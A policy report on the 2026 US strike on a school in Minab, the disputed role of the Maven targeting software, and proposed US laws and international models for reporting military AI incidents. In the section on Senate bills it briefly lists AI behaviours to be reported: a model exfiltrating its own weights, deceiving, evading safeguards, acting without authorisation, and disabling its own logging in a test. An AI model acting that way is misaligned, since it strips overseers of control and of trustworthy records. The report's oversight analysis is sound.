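On 4 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said "we're investigating that" and that the United States never targets civilians, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Three days later President Trump said, without giving evidence, that the strike was "done by Iran". The next day the open-source investigators at Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, striking next to the school, according to ProPublica.

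By June the government had moved closer to an admission, saying that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the neighbouring base, but it had not officially admitted harming civilians. In July, more than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had still not directly accepted blame or formally released any findings, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been struck.

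The Pentagon said it had assigned the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, which ran the campaign. According to KEYT, members of Congress say the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since. An independent investigator is of limited use if the command under investigation controls when others can read the result. In November the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing.

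In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission reported that the strike had killed 157 people and that there were reasonable grounds to believe it was an American war crime.

### What reporters learned about the review

Unnamed officials have supplied most of what the public knows about the Pentagon's findings. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary conclusion that the United States was responsible. Bloomberg published a much fuller account in September. Erfan (2026) summarises that account in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter strongly opposed to the Trump administration. The headline overstates the evidence, because the officials described several failures and reliance on AI was only one of them.

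One failure was outdated intelligence. American databases had listed the compound as a military site for years. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main intelligence database, so the correction never reached the people choosing targets. The school could also be found online, where Reuters found a local business listing and a website with dozens of photographs of pupils.

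Staff cuts removed another chance to catch the mistake. Hegseth had ordered the Pentagon to dismantle most of the teams that work to prevent civilian harm. According to Bloomberg's sources, about 90% of the staff had gone, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No civilian harm specialist looked at the Minab site before the strike.

Officials also described overreliance on Maven, which Palantir builds. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. With Maven, staff did in minutes what had previously taken hours. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not.

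### The dispute over AI's part

Officials told The New York Times in March that the error was probably an ordinary human mistake rather than the result of new technology. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports the same view from former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They spoke within three weeks of the strike, long before Bloomberg's sources described the almost finished review, so the later account deserves somewhat more weight. But officials also have reason to prefer some explanations to others, since those who defend the targeting software may blame its users and those who approved the strike may blame the software.

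Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The first point may be correct, but there would still be a serious problem if the people using Maven believed that it did identify such deficiencies.

The sources also differ on whether anyone received a warning. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three people said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about outdated intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency". This seems to conflict with the claim that Maven flagged no problem. Both could be true if the alerts only marked an entry as overdue for review, while staff expected Maven to detect that the entry contradicted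 newer images. The two accounts may also describe different software.

It is uncertain how the school became a target. One person told the *Washington Post*, which The Philadelphia Inquirer cites, that the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it for attack. Another mentioned an arms depot nearby and did not know whether someone had confused the two. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, which would be compatible with a recommendation from Maven.

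Claude, Anthropic's language model, also worked with Maven. The New York Times reported that Claude helped identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets. No public evidence shows whether it processed anything about the school.

### What has changed since

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target, check for grounds to disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and used AI more widely to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). The Decoder describes a related idea from targeting experts, in which software could compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and refer anomalies to a person.

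These changes would help if the main problem was that no one knew the site was a school, since an automatic comparison with an online map might well have identified it. They would help much less if CNN's sources are right that staff ignored warnings under time pressure, because staff could ignore the new warnings too. The Pentagon has not published its findings or any test of the new functions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the changes address the cause.

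Congress took up the issue of speed at a hearing on 16 September, where witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-assisted decisions under human control, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The scale of the war supports their concern. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

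### How US civilian harm assessments work

The American military has a procedure for finding out whether it has harmed civilians. In August 2022 Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, approved an action plan that created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, placed specialists in the commands that run operations, and called for a standard way to record and assess harm. DoD Instruction 3000.17 turned much of the plan into standing policy in December 2023.

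An assessment can begin with a drone's video or with information from almost anyone, including a soldier, a resident, a journalist or a group like Airwars. The command checks whether its forces were operating at that place and time. If they might have caused the harm, staff examine the available evidence and decide whether it is "more likely than not" that the operation harmed civilians. They don't have to find that anybody broke the law or made a mistake. The commander can order a separate investigation into what went wrong, as happened after Minab.

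Accepting reports from outsiders is a much more open way to start an inquiry than relying on the unit involved to report itself. Its weakness is that the military still judges its own operations and needs trained staff to do so. ProPublica reports that the Trump administration dismantled the programme set up under the 2022 plan. An inspector general later concluded that the military no longer had the people or tools to comply with two federal laws on civilian casualties. Outsiders can still submit reports, but the team has only one person, who cannot examine many of them.

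An assessment may contain very little about software, because staff can decide whether an air strike killed a civilian without finding out which program proposed the target. The Pentagon must by law report civilian casualties to Congress every year, including the date, place and type of each operation and an estimate of the dead, but it doesn't have to list any AI system involved. The count can also leave out whole categories of operation. The Pentagon acknowledged 153 civilian deaths for 2025, but this excluded everyone killed in its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026).

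In an earlier case, the public learned about the harm and the software's role from separate sources. In February 2024 American aircraft struck targets in Iraq. Central Command's chief technology officer told Bloomberg that month that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. The Pentagon later admitted in a review that the strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Without the officer's interview, researchers might never have connected al-Rawi's death with Maven. They still cannot tell whether the software misidentified something or the missile hit the right target and killed somebody nearby.

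### What an AI incident report would need

A useful report on Minab would need to help an investigator distinguish between bad data, a software failure and a rushed approval. The table lists the minimum information the report would need and what is public so far.

| Item | What to record | What is public about Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the data | The date of each image and database entry, and when a person last checked it | The database still treated the site as military; an analyst noted the changes in 2019 in a separate system |
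| Model version | The exact version and settings of Maven and any other model involved | Nothing; Palantir has since changed Maven |
| System's output | Every recommendation, score and warning, and who saw it | Disputed |
| Time spent on review | When each reviewer opened and closed the file, and what they looked at | Maven cut hours of work to minutes in general; no figure for this target |
| Approval | The role of everyone who accepted the target, and what each was told | Nothing official |

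A report that gives only one date for the data can mislead. A database entry might show an update in January 2026 even though the update only corrected a spelling and the image behind the entry came from 2012. Investigators would need to know when the image was taken, when someone judged the building to be military, and when someone last checked that judgement.

The exact record of Maven's output would resolve the conflict between Bloomberg's and CNN's sources. If, for example, Maven displayed a warning about the age of the entry and an officer closed it after four seconds, the military could require a second person to check a recent image before anyone can dismiss such a warning. If Maven displayed no warning, the military would need to tell its staff not to expect one, and Palantir would need to find out why it was missing. Palantir would need the old version of Maven to test this.

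Review time is informative mainly in combination with the other items. Reviewing 1,000 targets takes 1,000 hours at an hour each, but only 83 hours at five minutes each, which a team of ten could finish in a long day. But an analyst who spends an hour looking at a 2012 image will not see a playground built in 2017, so the log needs to show what each reviewer opened and for how long.

Automatic records are especially important because witnesses have reason to stay silent. Officials have described the Minab inquiry as an administrative investigation that can lead to discipline, so its witnesses lack the safety privilege that protects witnesses in military accident investigations. An officer who dismissed a warning would take a serious risk by admitting it. The report could identify people by role and keep their names in a separate file, but colleagues in a small targeting team would probably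 still recognise them.

### When is it an AI incident?

The OECD's definition of an AI incident covers harm from ordinary use as well as from malfunction, so Palantir's statement that its software was not at fault would not settle the question. The answer depends more on what Maven contributed, and the public evidence allows for at least four possibilities:

- **Maven only displayed the target.** Analysts had put the school on a list years earlier, and the software showed it on a screen. A paper map would have done the same, so this would hardly count as an AI incident.
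- **Maven recommended the target from old data.** This would be an AI incident even though the error was in the database and a person approved the strike, because the recommendation helped turn an old entry into an attack.
- **Maven gave a warning and staff ignored it.** The software would have worked as intended. The event could still count, because people used its recommendation while disregarding its warning.
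- **Maven gave no warning and staff assumed it would have.** This is probably the clearest case. People skipped a check because they thought the software had done it, even if nobody had designed the software to do so.

Even if AI made no error about the school, it could have contributed to the strike through the pace of the campaign. Without Maven, staff might not have been able to prepare 1,000 targets for one day. They might have left out a minor building beside a naval base, or had time to look at it properly. This would be very hard to prove, because an investigator would have to work out which targets a slower campaign would have struck.

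A reporting rule should not depend on resolving such questions first. A targeting team can quickly look up whether an AI system proposed, ranked or checked the target. If the rule used that test, a unit would report the strike as soon as it learned that a school had been hit. The US defence bills of 2026 contain their own definition of a covered AI incident.

This test could be too broad. Maven is so widely used that almost every mistaken strike could count as an AI incident, even one where an analyst misread a photograph and the software only stored it. Limiting the rule to strikes with suspected civilian harm or a wrongly identified target would keep the number manageable, and the words "proposed, ranked or checked" would exclude cases where the software only stored data. The rule would still collect some cases in which AI turned out to be irrelevant, but researchers need those for comparison,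 to find out whether targets from Maven are wrong more often than targets from analysts.

The other objection is that if the military calls Minab an AI incident, commanders might present it as a technical fault, although they chose the pace, accepted the cuts and approved the target. Calling it human error has a similar drawback, because it would give no one a reason to examine Maven or the databases that supplied it. Under either label, the law still requires the people who plan and order an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. A report form could reduce the problem by including separate questions about the data, the software and each human decision, instead of one question about the cause.

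### Lavender and accepted error

The argument so far depends on someone regarding the wrong target as a mistake. A military might instead decide beforehand to accept a certain share of wrong targets.

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew website Local Call published an investigation into an Israeli system called Lavender. Six Israeli intelligence officers told them that Lavender gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army approved it for general use after intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found the system about 90% accurate. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

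The Israeli military denied this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said analysts must examine each target independently. The two sides disagree about both what the software does and how carefully people checked its results. The military has not published the records that could settle either point, and the officers spoke anonymously, so the figures are allegations, though they are detailed and come from several people.

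If the 90% figure applied to everyone on the list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. The officers said the errors included police, civil defence workers and people who shared a militant's name or had received a militant's old phone. As with the X-ray model, a system with good average accuracy can still have a high error rate for a particular group.

If a rule required reports only of malfunctions, the army might not have to report any of these errors, because they fall within the expected rate. A rule based on harm would cover the death of someone wrongly marked as a militant, but only if somebody discovered the mistake. That may not happen, because a unit that has 20 seconds for each name before an attack is unlikely to spend days investigating afterwards.

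It is arguably reasonable to accept some errors, since people make them too and an army that demanded certainty could never fire. Air Force Times reports that Pentagon data from 2024 put human analysts at 84% accuracy in identifying objects in images, compared with about 60% for Maven, whose rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. These figures show that both people and machines make errors. They do not show how Maven performed at Minab, because they are old for software that developers update often and concern objects in images rather than entries in a database.

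A tolerated error rate is defensible only if someone keeps checking that the real rate is no higher. Suppose an army accepts that 10% of its targets will be wrong, and a separate team investigates 50 random strikes each month. If the true rate were 10%, the team would find ten or more wrong targets only about one month in 40. Finding ten would therefore justify a report and probably a pause, even if none of the errors looked unusual by itself. The report should also name the office that chose the 10% limit and give the evidence it relied on.

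Such checks would be difficult in enemy territory, where investigators often cannot visit the site or identify the dead. Investigators could use later satellite images, intercepted messages and information from residents, but would have to classify many strikes as uncertain. The Minab strike was easier to recognise as a mistake because so many children died and the school had a website. If 1% of the 13,000 targets in the first 38 days were wrong, there would have been 130 mistaken strikes, most of them on places far less conspicuous than a school.

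## The US defence bills of 2026

In May 2026, less than three months after the strike on the school in Minab, a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives proposed that the Pentagon collect reports of its AI failures. The Senate's defence committee proposed a repository of such failures in June. Two separate Senate bills would regulate the riskiest military uses of AI and the companies that supply it.

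### Where the proposals stand

The two committees wrote their proposals for the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy and authorises spending. The House proposal is section 1501 of the subcommittee's draft, dated 19 May, for the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The Senate committee approved its version on 10 June by 18 votes to nine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. The House passed its version on 22 July.

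On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) and its House counterpart released a negotiated text of the defence bill, which both chambers still had to vote on and the president had to sign. The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) calls this the final text, while Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) describes two versions.

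In its announcement, the Senate committee did not say whether section 1501 or the Senate repository had survived the negotiations. The research part of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) keeps a section on a repository of test facilities and includes a pilot of automated data security for AI, but neither requires incident reporting. Negotiators may have changed or dropped the provisions described below, so it is safest to treat them as proposals.

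### What the House programme would collect

Section 1501 would create one programme for the whole Department of Defense to report, track, analyse and fix AI failures. It would cover development, testing and purchasing as well as use in the field. A "covered AI incident" is an event in which an AI system does at least one of the following:

- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm;
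- operates outside approved safety, legal or mission guardrails;
- materially degrades the performance or reliability of a mission, in real use or in a realistic test;
- operates in a way that could, in reasonably foreseeable circumstances, have caused significant unintended harm.

The last item covers near misses. If software misidentifies a water truck as an ammunition truck and an officer removes it from the target list, the event probably qualifies, because another officer could foreseeably have approved the target. A near miss counts only if the possible harm was "significant". Actual harm has no minimum, so the programme would cover a $15,000 drone that hits a hill after its software misidentifies a river as a road, a loss too small for the Pentagon's accident classes.

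The word "causes" could exclude some of the most serious cases. If targeting software recommends striking a school because a database lists it as a military site, and a person approves the strike, the unit could argue that the database or the person caused the deaths. The OECD's definition avoids this argument by including harm that AI leads to indirectly. Another section of the same House draft, on updating the Pentagon's weapons policy, covers systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions to use force. Using those words in section 1501 would make it much harder to leave out a strike like the one at Minab.

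The programme would also collect reports of "covered AI vulnerabilities". These are exploitable weaknesses, vulnerabilities or systemic issues in an AI system or a related component that could materially affect a mission, compromise the system, create a safety risk or lead to unintended behaviour. Most of what this report calls hazards would fit this definition.

That category might have helped before the Minab strike. Anyone who knew that analysts' corrections were not reaching the main intelligence database could have reported the problem as a systemic issue years earlier. But the problem would have qualified only if the database counted as a "related component" of the targeting software. It is also unclear whether "exploitable" applies to systemic issues. If it does, a fault that no attacker could use might not count.

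Section 1501 directs the defence secretary to require reports to a designated official but doesn't specify who must report, so the secretary would decide whether the duty falls on the unit, the office that manages the software or the contractor. Reports must be "prompt", but the section sets no deadline in hours or days and no penalty for failing to report. By comparison, American units must report friendly fire within 48 hours.

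### From a report to a repair

The designated official would standardise reports, look for trends and issue alerts. The official would also sort each incident or vulnerability by whether it needs a local, programme-level or department-wide response, not by its severity. A fatal accident caused by one badly installed sensor might need only a local response, while a harmless error in software that every service uses might need a department-wide one. Sorting by response suits software better than classifying accidents by injury and cost, because it accounts for how many other units could have the same fault.

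For programme-level and department-wide cases, the secretary would coordinate whatever response seemed appropriate, such as retesting the system or restricting its use. Department-wide cases would also need a written corrective action plan. Before operational use could continue, someone would have to validate that any mitigation measures in the plan were in place.

Suppose several units report that their software confuses water trucks with ammunition trucks. The official decides that the problem needs a department-wide response. Under the plan, the contractor retrains the model, and officers must check a second image before they approve any truck. An inspector confirms that every unit has installed the new version and received the instruction, and the units start using the software again.

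That would satisfy the corrective action clause even if the new version still misidentified one water truck in 12. The clause requires proof that the department has carried out the measures, but not that they work. The secretary could order a retest, but would not have to. A complete feedback loop would need a retest on images of water trucks that the contractor had not used in training.

The official would also need evidence from the contractor and the unit. Section 1501 calls for a mechanism to give timely access to logs, system data and information about models. This is much stronger than California's law, which gives the state no power to demand a developer's logs. But Section 1501 doesn't require anyone to preserve the old version of a model. Another part of the House draft would create a registry of version histories for AI on the department's shared platforms, which would at least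 show which version a unit had been using.

### Protection for people who report

The programme's stated purposes are to find recurring faults, reduce risks and improve decisions about testing, buying and deploying AI. The subcommittee told the Pentagon to draw on established safety reporting schemes and to emphasise "non-punitive reporting".

Service members, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors at any tier could report through a protected channel. The department could not retaliate against anyone who reported in good faith, and could not take adverse personnel or contract action against them "on the basis of that report alone".

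The word "alone" weakens this protection. If an officer closes a warning after four seconds, approves the target and later reports the mistake, her commander could not discipline her merely for what she wrote. But on a literal reading he could use the software's log, which also shows the four seconds, even if he would never have opened it without her report. European aviation law goes further by generally keeping the report itself out of disciplinary proceedings.

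Section 1501 also creates no safety privilege. It requires procedures to protect sensitive, proprietary and classified information, but doesn't stop a legal investigator from reading the officer's admission. The Pentagon could fix this by applying the privilege it already uses in accident investigations.

The clause restrains only the department, so it does not stop companies from retaliating against contractors' staff. If an engineer at a small software firm reported a fault and the main contractor then dropped her firm, section 1501 would not help, although other whistleblower laws might.

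### What Congress would receive

The secretary would have to report to the congressional defence committees every year from 2027 to 2031. Each report would give the number of incidents and vulnerabilities and how the official had categorised them. It would also summarise trends, recurring risks and corrective actions, and recommend changes to policy. The report would have to be unclassified, but the secretary could add a classified annex. The programme would continue after 2031 without this reporting requirement.

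Section 1501 does not require the Pentagon to say how often units used the software. Without that figure, Congress could not tell whether a rise in reports meant worse software or wider use. Crash counts have the same problem when they are published without the number of miles driven.

The near-miss rule makes usage data even more important. Suppose targeting software proposes 400 targets a day, and officers reject 20 because it has misidentified the object. If each rejection needed its own report, one system would generate 7,300 reports a year. A daily total would be easier to produce and more informative. If the rejection rate rose from its normal 5% to 10% the day after an update, analysts would know to check the update. Officers could still write individual reports on unusual cases, such as a target removed only after aircraft had taken off.

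### The Senate committee's repository and target records

The Senate committee instead made its incident repository part of a broader set of rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the repository would track system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Much of the text came from a bill that Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on 8 June. The committee's Republican majority accepted it into the draft.

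"Unintended behaviour" would cover some events without proof of harm. For example, a patrol drone might leave its approved area for ten minutes and return without damaging anything or hurting anyone, but its operators did not intend it to leave. The House definition would probably also cover this event, as an operation outside approved guardrails.

The Senate rules go further on records. They would require systems to record "target selection data and logic", give controllers adequate monitoring data, and let people intervene or take manual control. Such records could settle the dispute over what Maven displayed before the Minab strike.

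Recording the "logic" is harder for a model that learned from data, because it has no written criteria like the Patriot's. The software could save the inputs, the score, the exact version and an estimate of which inputs affected the score most. A rule that listed these items would be more useful than one that required only "logic", which a contractor could claim to satisfy by storing only the final score.

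The records would also help enforce a principle elsewhere in the text, that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision by Senator Mark Kelly that is meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force. It is difficult to hold an officer responsible for approving a target if nobody can establish what the software showed her.

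The committee wanted both more military AI and more control over it. It largely endorsed the Pentagon's use of lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House draft similarly sets a goal of making new AI systems available on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release, subject to security and testing rules. Fast adoption makes incident reports more valuable, since 30 days of evaluation will miss some faults. It also means the model involved in an incident may be out of date by the time anyone has analysed what happened.

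### Gillibrand's bill on high-risk uses

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced S. 4656, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), on 2 June. The bill concentrates on approval before use. It designates several applications as "high-consequence", including autonomous weapons and AI that supports lethal targeting by combining intelligence or recommending targets. An official at least as senior as an under secretary of defence or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve these applications in writing.

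Before approval, the department would have to complete realistic tests and a legal review, and document the system's limitations and the ways it can fail. It would also need logs good enough to support an investigation, and a way to monitor the system continuously after deployment. The secretary would notify the armed services committees 15 days before the first deployment of a new category of application, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances.

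The list of limitations could prevent misunderstandings like the one reported with Maven. An approval document might have stated that Maven did not check the age of an entry, and analysts could then have been trained to check it themselves. Continuous monitoring could also find gradual failures that no single incident report would show.

The bill's definition of a "covered incident" is much less useful for mistaken strikes. Most of it concerns model security: theft of weights, attempts by foreign adversaries to gain access, tampering with training data, compromised suppliers and weaknesses that could allow misuse. It also covers attempts by a model to copy out its own weights, and worrying behaviour that the Pentagon did not already know about, such as deception, evasion of safeguards or unauthorised autonomous action.

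A wrong recommendation that killed civilians would not clearly fit any of these. The general clause on behaviour refers to risks to national security and to the department's own "operations, personnel, or systems", and does not mention civilians. The secretary could add an incident by deciding that the Pentagon needed timely notice of it. But the definition is meant to bring bad news to the Pentagon's attention, so it should not depend so heavily on the secretary asking for it.

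### The contractor bill

In October, Gillibrand and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that the act would apply mainly to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. The defence secretary would have 180 days to issue detailed regulations.

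Companies would have 72 hours from discovery to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights. For a serious vulnerability or worrying model behaviour, they would have seven days from discovering that the issue was "material". At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that the information they had given the Pentagon was still accurate and complete. That information would include their security practices, who can access the weights, and past cases in which models evaded safeguards or acted without instructions.

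The seven-day limit could have made a difference in the Hugging Face breach. If the bill had been law and OpenAI had been a covered contractor, it would have had to report the takeover of its internal service within seven days of recognising it as material. If it had done so on 5 July, the report would have been due by 12 July, while the attack on Hugging Face was still going on. But if it had taken until 20 July to decide that the takeover was material, it would have had until 27 July to report.

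Certification would put some pressure on companies to check again for incidents, because an executive who had to sign a statement in August would have reason to ask whether anything had happened since May. A false statement could also expose the company to much more serious consequences than a late report, as happened to Cruise after it gave federal investigators a false record.

The sponsors have different reasons for supporting the bill. Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was moving to deploy very powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". Banks emphasised the danger from insiders and from adversaries who steal American technology. These different reasons may help the bill attract votes from both parties, but they also explain why so much of it concerns security. A company that makes target-recognition software under a $15 million contract would fall below the threshold, even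 if its mistakes could kill many people.

The table applies the four proposals to events that could plausibly happen. Some entries depend on how officials would interpret the wording.

| Event | House programme | Senate repository | S. 4656's covered incidents | Contractor bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation software flies a cheap drone into a hill | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
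| An officer rejects a water truck that software identified as an ammunition truck | Yes, if significant harm was foreseeable | Yes, as a near miss | Probably not | Probably not |
| Software recommends a school from old data, and a person approves the strike | Arguable, because of the word "causes" | Arguable, if the software worked as designed | Only if the secretary asks for notice | Probably not |
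| A thief copies the weights of a model that the Pentagon uses | The weakness, if it is in a Pentagon system | Probably not | Yes | Yes, within 72 hours |
| A supplier's model switches off its own log in a company test | Only if the test is part of Pentagon work | Only if the test is part of Pentagon work | Yes, if it poses a significant risk | Yes, within seven days of the company finding it material |

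None of the proposals clearly covers the school strike, the event the public would most expect them to cover. A short addition to either committee's text could fix that by requiring a report whenever AI proposed, ranked or checked a target and the strike may have harmed civilians or hit the wrong target.

### Speed, secrecy and the burden on contractors

Commanders could reasonably object to the rule that operational use cannot continue until a fix is in place. Defence officials argue that the United States needs AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. If a department-wide fault appeared in missile-defence software during an attack, switching the software off could kill more people than the fault would. Section 1501 contains no wartime waiver, though the same House draft lets the secretary waive its rule on quantum computers case by case.

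The secretary could avoid the pause by deciding that the fault needed only a programme-level response. That would keep the defences running but remove the duty to write a corrective plan. A waiver with a stated reason and an end date would be better. The Pentagon could also restrict one function at a time. After the Tornado was shot down in 2003, the Army could have barred crews from firing at supposed anti-radiation missiles without confirmation, while still letting them engage ballistic missiles.

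The need for secrecy is a strong reason to limit who reads the reports, but it hardly justifies not writing them. A file explaining which camouflage fools a targeting model would be very valuable to an enemy. But armed forces already handle similar information about radars and missiles, and section 1501 requires procedures to protect such information. The greater danger is that the department will classify a lesson so highly that other units with the same software never receive it. The department could avoid this by issuing an alert that warns units not to trust, for example, the model's identification of trucks in snow, without describing how the error works.

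The burden on contractors depends heavily on how much the reporting rules overlap. A large AI company could have to report the theft of its weights to the Pentagon within 72 hours, to the EU within five days if it had signed the code of practice, and to California and New York if someone was hurt. The engineers trying to contain the theft would also have to provide slightly different facts for each report. A common first notice would save time. The cost of quarterly certification seems modest for a company with a $100 million contract, but the House programme could also cover small subcontractors, for which storing years of logs might be a significant expense.

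Suppliers also have a commercial reason not to report failures, because the Pentagon is their customer. Section 1501 forbids adverse contract action based on the report alone, but the Pentagon must remain free to stop buying a dangerous product. It could cancel the contract because of the fault the report revealed, and the supplier would lose as much money as if it had been punished for reporting. A fixed duty to report, with a penalty as in civilian rules, would at least mean that suppliers also risked something by staying quiet.

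Supporters of military AI can also support these rules. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) argues for them on grounds of safety, ethics and the department's legal obligations. Even a commander who cares only about winning has a reason to want them, because software that mistakes water trucks for ammunition trucks wastes missiles, and the first unit to notice the error may not be the one that most needs to know about it.

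### The Pentagon reporting on itself

Under section 1501, the secretary would choose the official who receives the reports, decide through that official how serious a response each one needs, and write the annual account for Congress. The Pentagon would also use the software and employ most of the people reporting. No outside body would check whether the Pentagon had left incidents out or put them in too low a category.

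Keeping the work inside the department has advantages. Its staff have the clearances, logs and knowledge of how units use the software, and an officer may speak more freely to a military safety office than to Congress. The US military already investigates accidents this way. But Minab shows the risk. For months, Central Command reportedly held the first version of an investigation into its own campaign.

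An independent audit would reduce that risk without moving the whole programme. Each year the department's inspector general could take 100 strikes from the operational records, check which of them met the definition of an incident, and see whether units had reported them. If eight qualified and the programme had received reports of only three, Congress would learn that most of the incidents in the sample had gone unreported, which the total number of reports would not show.

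The Pentagon might also struggle to do the work. Section 1501 provides no money or staff of its own, and without analysts the resulting database could easily go unread. The Senate text would rely on the department's operational test office to check that systems work in realistic conditions, but the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The department also has a poor record on similar duties, including the unfunded flight-data programme for Army helicopters and the cuts to civilian harm teams.

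### Allied and UN rules

The best-known international principles are less specific than the American proposals. NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, call for systems that people can trace, understand and switch off, but they don't require members to report failures. The 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons that governments endorsed at the UN in 2019 include risk assessment and mitigation during development, but they don't require incident reporting either.

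Britain's military air safety rules come closer in practice, because they already cover a drone releasing a bomb by mistake. But they apply only to aviation, so they would not cover the same kind of error in software that picks targets for artillery.

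## Who could read a shared database, and who would oversee it

The House programme for military AI failures would give Congress an unclassified annual summary, but leave the Pentagon largely free to decide who else could read the underlying reports. The nuclear industry has shared failure reports across borders since about 1980, in a database that the public cannot read. The database's members in 2020 included the United States, Iran, Russia and Ukraine, so governments that distrust each other can still share safety information.

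### How nuclear plants share their failures

The International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS) covers civilian nuclear power plants. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) run it jointly. The IAEA's *Incident Reporting Systems for Nuclear Installations* reports that 37 countries participated in 2022.

Each country appoints a national coordinator, who decides which events would interest plant operators abroad. Britain's coordinator works for the nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). According to ONR's *The Role of the UK National Coordinators for International Operating Experience Report* (2021), the coordinator looks through ONR's incident records for events with new lessons, discusses them with the companies that run the plants, and uploads the reports, most of which the companies have written.

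Reporting is voluntary, although a treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, obliges its members to share important experience through existing channels. The treaty alone does not guarantee much. The Convention on Nuclear Safety (2026) summary report lists 13 members that did not submit a national report for that year's review, though they include Angola, which has no nuclear plants.

The original guidelines, in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning the Operation of a Nuclear Power Plant*, call for a short report within a month of the event or its discovery, and a detailed one normally within three months. The NEA's staff then forward it to the other members within three working days. The guidelines cover near misses and series of individually unimportant incidents. A similar rule on series would suit the hospital's X-ray model, whose errors each looked ordinary.

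*International Reporting System for Operating Experience*, by Bilic Zabric and Zahradka, explains that the reports are open to people at regulators, power companies, equipment makers, research institutes and technical universities. These readers receive passwords according to their need to know, and may not pass the reports to anyone else. Under the original guidelines, a country could also mark a report "confidential". It then went only to a fixed list of recipients, who needed that country's permission to share it further. The NEA (2020) argues that restricting access encourages plants to be open about what went wrong.

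The public gets summaries, such as the NEA's 2020 volume, which presents lessons from 246 reports filed between 2015 and 2017 and describes six events in detail. The NEA and the IAEA also created a scale that rates the seriousness of nuclear events for the press and public, and the IAEA hosts a website where national authorities post events. Countries can publish more if they choose, even though the international database is restricted. The American regulator, the NRC, for instance, posts its own notices online in its *Event Notification Reports*.

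Plants learn from the reports in several ways. Users get an email when a new report appears, and the coordinators meet every year to choose topics for further study. Countries gave more than 20 presentations on recent events at the 2025 meeting, according to the NEA's *Discussing incident reporting systems*. According to the IAEA's *Now Available*, the German technical organisation GRS checks whether foreign lessons apply to German plants and writes recommendations where they do. Without these checks, a plant manager would have to notice for herself that a faulty valve abroad resembled one in her own plant.

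Even so, the NEA found that some events in the 2015–2017 reports resembled earlier ones, and took this as a sign that plants had not always carried out corrective actions effectively. An IAEA safety officer said the agency's review missions had identified insufficient use of past experience as a root cause of several significant events.

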